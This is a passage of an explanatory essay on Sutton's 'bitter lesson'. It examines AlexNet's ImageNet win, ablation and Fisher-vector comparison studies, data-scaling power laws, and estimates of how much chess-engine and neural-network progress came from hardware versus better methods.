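The two older systems averaged the predictions of several classifiers, while AlexNet's figure comes from one network, which averaged its predictions over ten versions of each test image (five crops and their mirror images). Without this averaging, its top-5 error was 18.3%, still more than seven points below the best earlier result. The final paper replaced the errors of 39.7% and 18.9% given for AlexNet in an early abstract on the conference's website, though people still quote them.

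In the 2012 contest, the team entered under the name SuperVision. Its best-known result, 15.3%, combined seven networks, two of which had trained on many more images than the contest supplied:

| Entry in 2012 | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| One network with an extra layer, trained first on 15 million ImageNet images | 16.6% |
| Five networks | 16.4% |
| Those five and two that trained first on the 15 million images | 15.3% |
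| Runner-up, several classifiers on Fisher vectors | 26.2% |

AlexNet's 16.4% error rate is the fairest figure to compare with the runner-up's, since both systems used only the contest's training images and combined several models. That makes the lead 9.8 percentage points instead of 10.9. Even a single network was eight points ahead, so neither the extra images nor the averaging explains the win.

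Chance does not explain SuperVision's lead either. The 2012 test set had 100,000 images, and SuperVision got about 9,750 more of them right than the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues recalculated the scores on many random samples of the test images. The 99.9% ranges for the error rate were 16.0% to 16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. Luck could have affected Deep Blue's six-game chess match much more. The ranges do not show how much better either team might have done with more time to tune its system.

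SuperVision also won the contest's second event, in which a program had to name an object and draw a box around it. Its error was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for the next team, even though its method for finding the box was simpler. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a slightly deeper network on 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the previous best published result.

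The contest is strong evidence for part (d) of Sutton's claim, that general methods overtake systems built on domain knowledge, but weaker evidence of why they do. The two leading teams had the same 1.2 million labelled images available, so AlexNet won by getting more out of the data, not by having more of it. The network learned its features, had many layers, used a different method against overfitting and needed days of computation on two GPUs. The contest result cannot separate the effects of these differences.

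### What was old and what was new

Convolutional networks were more than 20 years old in 2012. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima had described the neocognitron, a layered network that could recognise a pattern after it moved. Later in the decade several groups found that backpropagation could train networks with multiple layers. Yann LeCun, who had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, combined the two ideas and got good results on handwritten digits.

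The approach then stalled. Networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that starting from random weights could not work. In the 2017 prologue to their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the real obstacle had been a shortage of labelled data and computation. AlexNet started from random weights, which supports their explanation, but it also used ReLUs and dropout, which the networks of the 1980s lacked.

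Others had also trained convolutional networks on GPUs before AlexNet. In 2011 DanNet, which Dan Cireşan and others built in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. But the contests used much smaller sets of images than ImageNet, and the wins did little to change the minds of most computer-vision researchers. Ilya Sutskever thought that neural networks would keep improving with more data and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast GPU code for convolutional networks to use on a much smaller image set.

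AlexNet also drew on earlier techniques. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published on ReLUs in 2010, and other researchers had trained on altered copies of images for years. AlexNet's main novelty was combining these techniques at a size nobody had tried on so many labelled photographs, and splitting one network across two GPUs.

### The contests of 2013 and 2014

The next contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three combined, and most of them used deep convolutional networks. Clarifai, a company founded by Matthew Zeiler, won with an error of 11.7%. Its entry averaged several large networks whose designs Zeiler had improved by visualising what a network's layers detected. But a team from Saint Petersburg State University that drew on AlexNet's design had an error of 20.9%, worse than a single AlexNet had achieved the year before.

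Almost all of the 36 teams in 2014 used convolutional networks. Google's entry, GoogLeNet, won with an error of 6.7%. It had more and wider layers than AlexNet, and it limited the computation with extra layers that compressed the data between steps. A group from the University of Oxford, known as VGG, came second with 7.3%, using networks with up to 19 layers. VGG had come third in 2012 with Fisher vectors and an error of 27.0%, so its error fell by nearly three quarters in two years on the same test images.

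| Year | Best entry using only the contest's training images | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, handcrafted features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional network | 6.7% |

The training images did not change between 2012 and 2014, so more labelled data cannot explain why the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. The improvement must have come from the networks' design, their size and how the teams trained them. Russakovsky and colleagues note that methods based on Fisher vectors still performed strongly in every contest up to 2014.

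The winning error fell further, to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

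## Image recognition experiments that isolated network design, data and training

The ImageNet contest could not show which of AlexNet's differences from the Fisher vector systems gave it the lead. Researchers therefore tested the differences one at a time, first by changing AlexNet and then by changing the competing systems.

### Removing parts of AlexNet

Krizhevsky and colleagues retrained their network without some of its parts and reported how many percentage points each part was worth:

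| Change to AlexNet | Rise in top-1 error | Rise in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |
| Halve the filters in the first four convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Remove the brightness normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Stop shifting the colours of training images | over 1 | – |
| Pool over groups that do not overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Brightness normalisation makes filters compete by dividing each output by a number that grows with the outputs of neighbouring filters at the same place in the image. With AlexNet's settings, an output of 100 becomes about 44 if its neighbours' outputs are 0, and about 23 if four neighbours also have outputs of 100. Real neurons inhibit each other in a similar way.

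On the 2010 test images, AlexNet's top-1 error was 8.2 percentage points lower than that of the best Fisher vector system. Removing any one of these parts would have left most of that lead, since the largest loss in the table is about 2 points.

Removing the middle layers gives the strongest evidence that depth matters, because each holds only about 1% of the parameters. But removing a layer also removes computation. The third convolutional layer does about a fifth of AlexNet's multiplications, so this ablation doesn't fully separate the effect of depth from that of computation.

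The table leaves out the parts that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and also without the cropped and mirrored copies of the images, but they gave no error rates for either case. They ranked ReLUs as the most important of the design's unusual features, ahead of the two GPUs, the normalisation and the overlapping pooling, but they measured only how ReLUs affected training speed on a smaller network, not accuracy.

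Later designs suggest which parts of AlexNet were dispensable. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses an AlexNet-style network that keeps the five convolutional layers, ReLUs, dropout and overlapping pooling. It drops the split between two GPUs and replaces AlexNet's normalisation with batch normalisation, which rescales outputs using averages over a batch of training images. It also shrinks the input to the first fully connected layer from 9,216 numbers to 2,304. With 1,000 categories, the network would have about 34 million parameters, a little more than half as many as AlexNet.

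### Giving Fisher vectors the same advantages

Any image classifier can be trained on altered copies of its images, but before 2014 researchers did this mainly with neural networks. VGG, the Oxford group from the ImageNet contests, tested how much of the networks' lead over other classifiers came from such training practices.

The experiments used the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. A VOC picture can show several kinds of object, so the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP) instead of top-5 error. For each category, the program ranks the test images by its confidence that they contain the object. Suppose two images contain buses and the program ranks them first and third. Precision is 1 at the first bus image and 2/3 at the second, since two of the top three images contain buses, so the average precision is roughly (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. The mAP is the mean over all 20 categories, and higher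 is better.

Details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of method. *The devil is in the details* (Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues, 2011) compared five ways of summarising an image, using the same SIFT descriptions and the same type of classifier for each. Fisher vectors did best, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 61.7%, compared with about 56% for a bag of visual words. Another method lost five to seven points when the team changed a single setting, the number of typical patches to which it matched each patch. That loss was about as large as the gap between Fisher vectors and the bag of visual words.

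Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues then compared Fisher vectors with three convolutional networks in *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014). They trained the networks on ImageNet, removed the last layer, and used the 4,096 outputs of the layer before it to describe each VOC image. A linear classifier learned the VOC categories from these outputs, as it did from the Fisher vectors. The altered copies were ten crops and mirror images of each picture.

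| Training and test images | Fisher vectors | Medium-sized network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 65.4% | 77.0% | 11.6 points |
| Ten altered copies of each | 68.0% | 79.9% | 11.9 points |
| Ten altered copies, network in greyscale | 68.0% | 77.0% | 9.0 points |

Using altered copies of the images improved both methods by almost the same amount, so this doesn't explain the gap between them. Nearly all the gain came from cropping, since mirroring alone changed each score by at most a few hundredths of a point.

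Colour explains about a quarter of the gap between the network and the Fisher vectors. The Fisher vectors in the table used only brightness, and the network lost about three points when the team retrained it on greyscale images. Adding handcrafted colour features to the Fisher vectors helped less, gaining one point on the original images and nothing once the team used altered copies.

The team also retrained the network to describe each image with only 128 numbers, and it still scored 78.6%. The best Fisher vectors had about 84,000 numbers, so the network's advantage didn't come from longer descriptions.

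The Fisher vector's scores on this test showed no sign by 2014 of the levelling-off in part (b) of Sutton's claim. In 2010, *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification* (Perronnin et al.) raised its score from 47.9% to 58.3% by refining the calculation, using only SIFT descriptions and a linear classifier. Chatfield's two studies raised it to 61.7% and then 68.0%. The score rose 20 points in four years with the same handcrafted patch descriptions, although some of the later gain came from a technique borrowed from neural networks.

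The comparison was still unequal in one respect, because the networks had already trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images, while the Fisher vectors learned only from VOC, which has about 5,000 training images. In the ImageNet contest, both methods used the same labelled images but prepared them differently. The networks led by a wide margin in both comparisons, so neither difference is likely to explain their lead.

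*HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compared a network with two handcrafted methods on microscope images of cells, using the same training and test sets. On the original images, Fisher vectors were 91.6% accurate, a bag of words 89.8% and the network 88.9%. Adding altered copies of the images improved the two handcrafted methods by about four points on average, but the network gained more and overtook both. On this smaller problem, learned features were better only when the network had enough examples, even if many were variations on the same images.

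### Making Fisher vectors deeper

A Fisher vector system has few layers, and in the standard version the labels affect only the last one. Several groups tested whether changing that would improve the system.

In a standard system, one Fisher vector summarises the whole image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, instead computed one for each of many small, overlapping regions. They used the image labels to compress these vectors, joined each 2 × 2 block of neighbours, and used the results as input to a second Fisher vector calculation. This let the second stage describe arrangements of patches, much as AlexNet's later layers detect combinations of edges.

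They reported that the deeper version performed significantly better than standard Fisher vectors and was competitive with deep networks, while needing less computation to train. This supports the view that depth was part of AlexNet's advantage, because the system still started from SIFT and handcrafted colour features. But the extra layer also used the labels, so the experiment changed both depth and learning.

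Other researchers extended learning to more of the system. Perronnin and Larlus (2015), in *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, replaced the linear classifier with several fully connected layers trained by backpropagation. *Deep Fisher Kernels* describes a system in which training also adjusts the vocabulary of typical patches to suit the classification task. Both papers reported significant gains over standard Fisher vectors. Accuracy rose as the labels shaped more of the system, even though the patch descriptions were still handcrafted.

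If handcrafted features contain useful information that networks miss, combining the two should work better than either alone. Simonyan and colleagues found that it did on ImageNet, while Chatfield and colleagues found that the benefit on VOC depended on the network. Adding Fisher vectors raised the score of their smallest network, the one most like AlexNet, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but raised that of a better network only from 80.10% to 80.14%.

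That pattern suggests that better networks had already learned whatever the Fisher vectors could add. One exception they cite is another group's network, which scored 84.2% alone on the VOC 2012 images and 90.3% when combined with a complex handcrafted system. So handcrafted methods could still be useful two years after AlexNet, at least on a benchmark for which researchers had spent years refining them.

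### More examples for handcrafted templates

Many object detectors of the period used templates built on HOG, a handcrafted feature set that counts edge directions over a grid. The program slides each template, a grid of weights, over the image and gives a high score where the edges match. Because a bus looks different from the front and the side, a detector usually has several templates and takes the best match.

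Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, tested whether such detectors would keep improving with more training examples. They collected new photographs for 11 VOC categories and had people draw boxes around the objects, which raised the number of labelled objects from 6,167 to 81,075.

At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse. Training balances errors on the examples against a penalty for extreme weights. As the number of examples grows, the total error grows and outweighs the penalty, so the detector overfits. The researchers fixed this by resetting the balance for each amount of data, which standard software did not do.

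Even then, the gains shrank quickly after about 10 templates with 100 examples each. Scores were still rising on a logarithmic scale, but so slowly that even motorbikes, the category with the steepest curve, would need about 10^12 examples to reach 95%.

The researchers then changed the model and kept the HOG features. A part-based detector divides the template into pieces, such as an eye or a mouth, that can move relative to one another. Different templates can then share the same eye, and the detector can recognise an arrangement it never saw in training. On a test of face detection, with people marking the position of the parts in the training images, the scores were:

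| Detector, all on HOG features | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Separate templates for whole faces | 76% |
| Templates that share parts, only in arrangements seen in training | 85% |
| Parts free to form new arrangements | 91% |

The last detector needed fewer than 200 training faces, while the separate templates were trained on 900. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the separate templates would need 10^10 faces to match it, which is more than the number of people alive. At that rate, the templates would gain only about two points for each tenfold increase in data.

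The designers built in the knowledge that faces have parts that move, and this helped far more than any number of labelled faces they could have collected. Much of the gain depended on the marked parts, and the detector scored only 79% when it had to find the parts itself.

Some handcrafted features do keep improving with more data. Fisher vectors improved with larger training sets, provided that the vectors were also made longer. The part-based results show that the levelling-off with HOG came from the simple model built on it, though the part-based detectors also levelled off because their size was fixed. Zhu and colleagues expected the greatest gains to come from better representations and learning algorithms that could use large datasets efficiently, which is roughly what AlexNet had already begun to do.

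### What a power law means

Learned features also bring smaller gains as data increases. Researchers often describe this with a power law, in which the error *E* depends on the number of training examples *n*:

E = a × n^(−b)

Here *a* sets the overall level of error, and *b* sets how fast it falls. Suppose a network has an error of 40% with 100,000 images, and *b* is 0.3 (invented figures). Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.3), which is about a half:

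| Training images | Error |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 million | 20% |
| 10 million | 10% |
| 100 million | 5% |

Every tenfold increase in the number of images halves the error, so the curve never becomes flat. But the first halving takes 900,000 extra images and the third takes 90 million. Doubling the data always cuts the current error by about 19%. In practice, researchers may add a constant for errors that more data can't remove, such as those caused by wrong labels.

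In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu fitted curves of this kind to neural networks for image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. The same year, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained image networks on 300 million images and found that performance on other vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images. This means performance rose by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in images, as it had with the HOG templates, but the networks were still improving on datasets far larger than any Zhu and colleagues could test.

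These results support part (a) of Sutton's claim, that a general method keeps improving with scale, here the amount of training data. As with search depth in chess, each further gain requires a larger increase in scale than the last.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested AlexNet with more data. They trained a version with a sixth convolutional layer on 15 million images, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the contest images. Its top-5 error was only 1.6 points below AlexNet's, and the added layer may account for some of that difference. Averaging five ordinary networks did slightly better without any extra images.

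The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In the VOC 2012 results listed by Chatfield and colleagues, one network's score rose from 78.7% to 82.8% when its developers extended its ImageNet training from 1,000 categories to 1,512. The added categories were close in meaning to those of VOC, so the same number of randomly chosen categories might have helped less.

### Using learned features for other tasks

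A network trained on ImageNet could have learned features that work only for its 1,000 categories. SIFT doesn't carry this risk because it wasn't fitted to a particular set of labels. The team tested whether the network's features would work on VOC by keeping them fixed and training only a new linear classifier.

Ali Razavian and colleagues were among the first to try this, and they reached 77.2% on VOC 2007, more than nine points above the best Fisher vectors. Chatfield's group then found that the networks that did best on ImageNet generally did best elsewhere too. Of their three networks, the one most like AlexNet had an ImageNet top-5 error of 16.7%. The other two had errors of 13.7% and 13.1%, and scored two to three points higher on VOC. The largest network took three weeks to train on one GPU, while the smallest took five days.

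On Caltech-101, which has 102 categories, the largest network's features gave 87.8% accuracy with only 30 training images per category. A network with tens of millions of parameters could not have learned much from so few images alone. It had already learned general features from ImageNet, so the Caltech-101 images were needed only to determine which combinations of those features mattered.

Fine-tuning the features on the new images helped further. On VOC 2007 it raised the score by 2.7 points to 82.4%, even with only 5,011 training images.

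Object detection was a harder test, since the program also has to find each object. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues introduced in late 2013, first picks out about 2,000 regions that might contain something and then runs a convolutional network on each. It scored 53.7% on the VOC 2010 detection test, compared with 33.4% for the standard part-based detector. Zhu and colleagues had shown that built-in knowledge of parts improved detection more than a tenfold increase in examples of the same categories. R-CNN made up for the shortage of VOC examples by training its network first on a million ImageNet images of other things and then on VOC.

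The main difference in how the two approaches use data is that extra photographs improve every layer of a network but leave the SIFT descriptions as Lowe designed them. More labelled photographs can still improve the classifier on top of SIFT, and in the experiments of Perronnin et al. even photographs from loosely organised Flickr groups helped. Training for a new task can also start from the trained network.

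These tests were fairly favorable to the networks, however, because VOC and Caltech contain everyday photographs, and many of their categories, such as dogs and cars, also appear in ImageNet. Good results on them show that the features work on other photographs, but not that they work on every kind of image.

### Why the contributions do not add up

AlexNet's ablations don't show how much of its lead came from depth, data or regularisation (methods against overfitting). The increases in top-1 error from the ablations add up to about 6.5 points, close to the network's 8.2-point lead, but each figure shows the value of one part when all the others are present. The total would be meaningful only if the parts worked independently, and the experiments show that they did not.

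Zhu and colleagues found that, with few training examples, adding templates to a detector eventually made it worse because each template had too few examples to learn from. With many examples, the larger detector performed better. The benefit of a larger model therefore depends on the amount of data. The cell image results show the same dependence on data, since the network went from last place to first when the researchers added altered copies of the images.

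In AlexNet, the choices depended on each other even more closely. The network's size was useful only because 1.2 million images, cropping and dropout kept it from overfitting. A small test network trained six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh units. If the same was true of the full network, training it with tanh units would have taken about a month instead of under a week, and Krizhevsky could have tried only a dozen versions, one after another, in his year of adjustments.

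An ablation cannot measure that last effect, because it starts from a design that many low-compute experiments had already improved. It also doesn't show what the researchers would have built without the missing part. By their own account, they would have used a much smaller network without cropping, so the fair comparison is with the best small network, not an overfitted AlexNet.

A cleaner experiment would train Fisher vector systems and convolutional networks on several fractions of ImageNet, use the same altered copies of the images for both, and choose the best size of each system for each amount of data. The results would show how much data the learned features need to outperform Fisher vectors, and how much of the gap at 1.2 million images comes from the data. The experiment would still have to account for computation, because larger networks take longer to train and the researcher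 has to decide how long to train each system.

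## How much of the progress came from hardware and how much from better methods

An ablation measures how much one part contributed to one system. It cannot explain why chess programs and image classifiers kept improving for years, because computers and methods were both changing. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of that improvement came from each.

### Effective computation

Most of these studies treat performance as depending on effective computation, which is a product of two numbers:

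effective computation = actual computation × algorithmic efficiency

Actual computation is the number of operations a system performs, counted during play for a chess program and during training for an image network. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves compared with a reference method. A method that reaches the same accuracy as the reference with a quarter of the operations has an efficiency of 4.

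Suppose that over ten years training computation grows 1,000-fold and better methods make training 10 times as efficient (invented figures). Effective computation then grows 10,000-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the growth on a logarithmic scale. A 1,000-fold increase is three tenfold steps and a tenfold increase is one, so computation accounts for three quarters of the growth and better methods for one quarter.

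In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared the contributions of computation and algorithmic efficiency to the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018. Training computation grew 300,000 times and efficiency an estimated 25 times, which together multiplied effective computation by 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that increase came from the growth in training computation. Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low.

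Better chips account for little of the 300,000-fold increase in training computation. At the original rate of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, hardware would have improved eightfold in six years. The rest came from larger budgets and the use of many chips at once. Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computation, but AI developers increased training computation far faster than the price fell.

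### Estimating hardware's part in chess

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. She estimated how many of those points came from faster hardware and credited the rest to software. She concluded that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go, though she called the chess estimates very noisy.

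One reason for the noise is that estimates of the value of a doubling in speed differed. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace used another rating list to estimate what the extra cores and the new operating system were worth, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubled processor speed. The usual figure on chess forums was 60, and the rule of thumb from Belle's era was 100.

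These differences greatly change the estimate of hardware's share. If speed doubles every two years and ratings rise by 100 points over the same period, hardware accounts for 30% of the progress when a doubling is worth 30 points, 60% when it is worth 60, and all of it when it is worth 100. Grace thought the last result implausible because one engine, Rybka, had gained about 200 points between versions on equal hardware.

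Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted a line through the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, plotted against computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. For 104 results in Go, the gain was almost the same, 246 points per tenfold increase, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

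The 88% is not hardware's share of the progress, because programmers improved their methods over the same decades and a line fitted to computing power alone also includes the effect of those improvements. Thompson and colleagues defended a causal reading by pointing to experiments in which more computing power improved results. The Belle and Fritz experiments show that extra search makes a program stronger, but not that it produced 88% of the historical gain.

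### Running engines on the wrong hardware

Running the old and new programs on the same machine avoids much of this guesswork. Hippke (2021) tried old engines on modern computers in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He had earlier slowed down a modern engine, Stockfish 8, by repeatedly halving its thinking time, and played each version against the one before. He estimated that at the speed of a 1997 PC it would still have a rating of about 3,000, and that a 1994 PC would have been enough for Kasparov's level, which IBM needed 480 special chips to reach.

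The estimate of the slowed engine's strength comes from adding up rating differences between copies of one engine, not from games against people. Self-play tends to exaggerate such differences, so the slowed engine may have been stronger than estimated.

The reverse test matched Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern processor, which let Rebel search about 200 times as many positions per move as it could on its original PC. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 Elo points behind, with an error margin of 63.

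| Engine and hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Rebel 6 on a 1994 PC | 2415 |
| Rebel 6 on modern hardware | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 on modern hardware | 3630 |

The total gain is 1,215 points, of which new hardware gave Rebel 274. Hippke therefore credited 23% to computation and 77% to better methods.

Measuring progress by effective computation instead of Elo points gives a different split for the same two engines. Hippke found that Stockfish 13 played about as well as Rebel with 1/800 of the thinking time, an 800-fold gain in efficiency. Hardware improved about 200-fold, which accounts for 44% of the growth in effective computation on a logarithmic scale, nearly twice its share of the Elo points.

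The two answers differ because extra computation helped the newer engine more. Rebel gained about 36 points for each doubling of computation. Stockfish gained 941 points from its last 800-fold increase, or about 98 per doubling. Some of that difference could come from combining rating lists compiled 25 years apart. If the difference is real, no single curve of performance against effective computation fits both engines.

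Hippke also compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021, a period in which a good PC became about eight times faster. Eight times the computation raised the old version's rating by 189 points, and it needed 32 times the computation to match the new one. On equal hardware, the new version was 379 points stronger on one rating list and 631 points stronger in self-play. Hippke divided the 189 points by each of these gaps and attributed 30–50% of the progress to computation.

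But a gap measured on equal hardware leaves out the gain from hardware. The whole improvement, from the old version on an old PC to the new version on a new one, is 189 + 379 = 568 points, so hardware's share is a third, or 23% with the self-play figure. This also weakens his suggestion that hardware's share falls from about half over ten years to about a fifth over 25.

Stockfish 13 scores positions partly with a neural network. Its developers used computation to train that network before any game began. The comparison counts only computation during play, so the benefit of the training is counted as part of the share for better methods.

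Other researchers have put hardware's share much higher. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) report in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that a study by Tom Adamczewski, which kept clock speed fixed, found hardware roughly twice as important as software in chess. Estimates of hardware's share run from about a quarter to two thirds, and much of the spread comes from differences in accounting.

### AlexNet's accuracy with less training

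Hernandez and Brown measured how much training computation newer image-recognition networks needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of an AlexNet they had retrained. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes needed to reach that accuracy.

| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
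|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, needed more than twice as many operations as AlexNet per pass over the training data, but it reached AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh of the passes. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times better over the same seven years.

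The 44-fold gain is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Shrinking the size of the newer networks' training adjustments smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Hernandez and Brown thought the true gain was larger because their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it omits any compute AlexNet saved over earlier systems. That saving could be enormous, since the handcrafted detectors of the period would have needed an impossible number of examples to make similar gains. But if the older method could never have reached the target, the saving is infinite and no longer a useful measure.

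### Splitting the gains on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining networks. They fitted a formula to the accuracy of more than a hundred ImageNet models, with training computation, the number of training images and the year as inputs. They used the year as a proxy for improvements in methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu then had to divide the gains in accuracy among inputs that affect one another. In an invented example, a better method alone adds 10 points of accuracy, more computation alone adds 4, and the two together add 20. If the method is counted first, it gets 10 points and computation gets the other 10. If computation is counted first, it gets 4 points and the method gets 16. They averaged each input's share over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. In this example, the method would get 13 points and computation 7.

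Their results depended on which models they compared:

| Comparison | Better methods | Training computation | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Across all the comparisons, better methods accounted for 25% to 70% of the gain and computation for roughly 30% to 55%. Methods mattered more in the early years after AlexNet, and computation later.

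They also estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months for seven years gives a gain of about 650 times. The ends of the range give gains of about 10 times and about 2 million times, so the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured is well inside it. The range is wide partly because the set of published models is small and uneven, and several quite different versions of the formula fitted it almost equally well.

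The result also depends on the chosen accuracy. In their model, the halving time was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and 6.7 months for 80%, but only 0.7 months for 88%, which was close to the record at the time. Early networks would have needed almost unlimited computation to reach accuracy that high, so newer methods get nearly all the credit. Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem but found almost no difference over a lower range of accuracies. Efficiency doubled every 16 months at AlexNet's level and every 17 months at ResNet-50's.

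### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The efficiency gain from a better method may depend on the speed of the computer running it, as alpha-beta search shows. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta makes a four-ply chess search about 600 times smaller and an eight-ply search about 750,000 times smaller. A computer fast enough to search eight plies therefore gains far more from the same method, so there is no single answer to how much of the improvement came from alpha-beta and how much from the faster computer.

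In neural networks, the benefit of a newer method can also depend on how much computation is available. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt a 1989 digit-recognition network. Modern techniques such as ReLUs and dropout more than halved its error rate without extra data or computation. But a miniature vision transformer, a more recent type of network, did poorly when he limited it to the 1989 network's computation.

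Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed using two matches to measure how much newer engines gain from being suited to larger computers. The first would find how little computation a new engine needs to equal an old one on old hardware, and the second would find how much the old engine needs to equal the new one on new hardware. If the new engine needs 1/100 of the old engine's computation in the first match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's in the second, much of the new engine's advantage comes from being better suited to larger computers.

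Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, and that Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth as much. The similar ratios suggest little adaptation over eight years, but the second comes from only ten games, and he did not test at 2013 computing speeds.

The strongest evidence for scale-dependent methods comes from language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods doubled effective computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that figure by training small networks with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, these innovations gave less than a tenfold gain.

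Most of the missing gain appeared at larger scale, in a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave an estimated total gain of 3,360 times from all methods. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from changes whose benefits grow with scale.

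Their reference method also determined how fast progress seemed to be. They considered a series of transformers with the same design and growing training budgets. Its efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as models grow, but it does not rise when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Their networks had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 budgets is long, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large one over that distance. They also acknowledged that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Even so, the difference between 7.9 and 29 is a direct measurement, and it shows that the gain was not constant.

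Later work has not settled how to measure progress from better methods when the gains may depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as less computation for the same capability and as more capability for the same computation, but had too few models to test whether the gains depend on scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a single rate of algorithmic progress for simplicity, but notes that a method whose capability rises more steeply with computation most benefits developers with more computation.

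### Better methods that contain no domain knowledge

People often shorten Sutton's claim to scale against knowledge, but many of the improvements in these studies are neither. Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain mainly to five techniques that they called "relatively task-agnostic":

- Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs during training.
- Residual connections let a layer's input skip past it and rejoin its output.
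- Sparsity removes many of the connections between layers.
- Architecture search uses a program to try out network designs.
- Better scaling balances a network's depth, width and image size.

Researchers had to invent these methods, which are not simply more computation. None contains information about dogs or cars, and most also work outside image recognition.

In chess, the gains from better methods are a more even mix of general and chess-specific improvements. Alpha-beta is a general algorithm, and programmers have found better ways to prune the search. But they also improved the chess-specific terms in their evaluation functions, and then added learned ones. Hippke compared whole engines, so the 77% he attributes to better methods combines all of these and doesn't show how much came from chess knowledge.

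These improvements complicate Sutton's account of how researchers spend their time. Batch normalisation and residual connections made a general method use its computation better, so developing them was neither building in knowledge nor waiting for faster computers. The transformer results suggest that this kind of work can become more valuable as computation grows, whereas Sutton expected built-in knowledge to lose its advantage.

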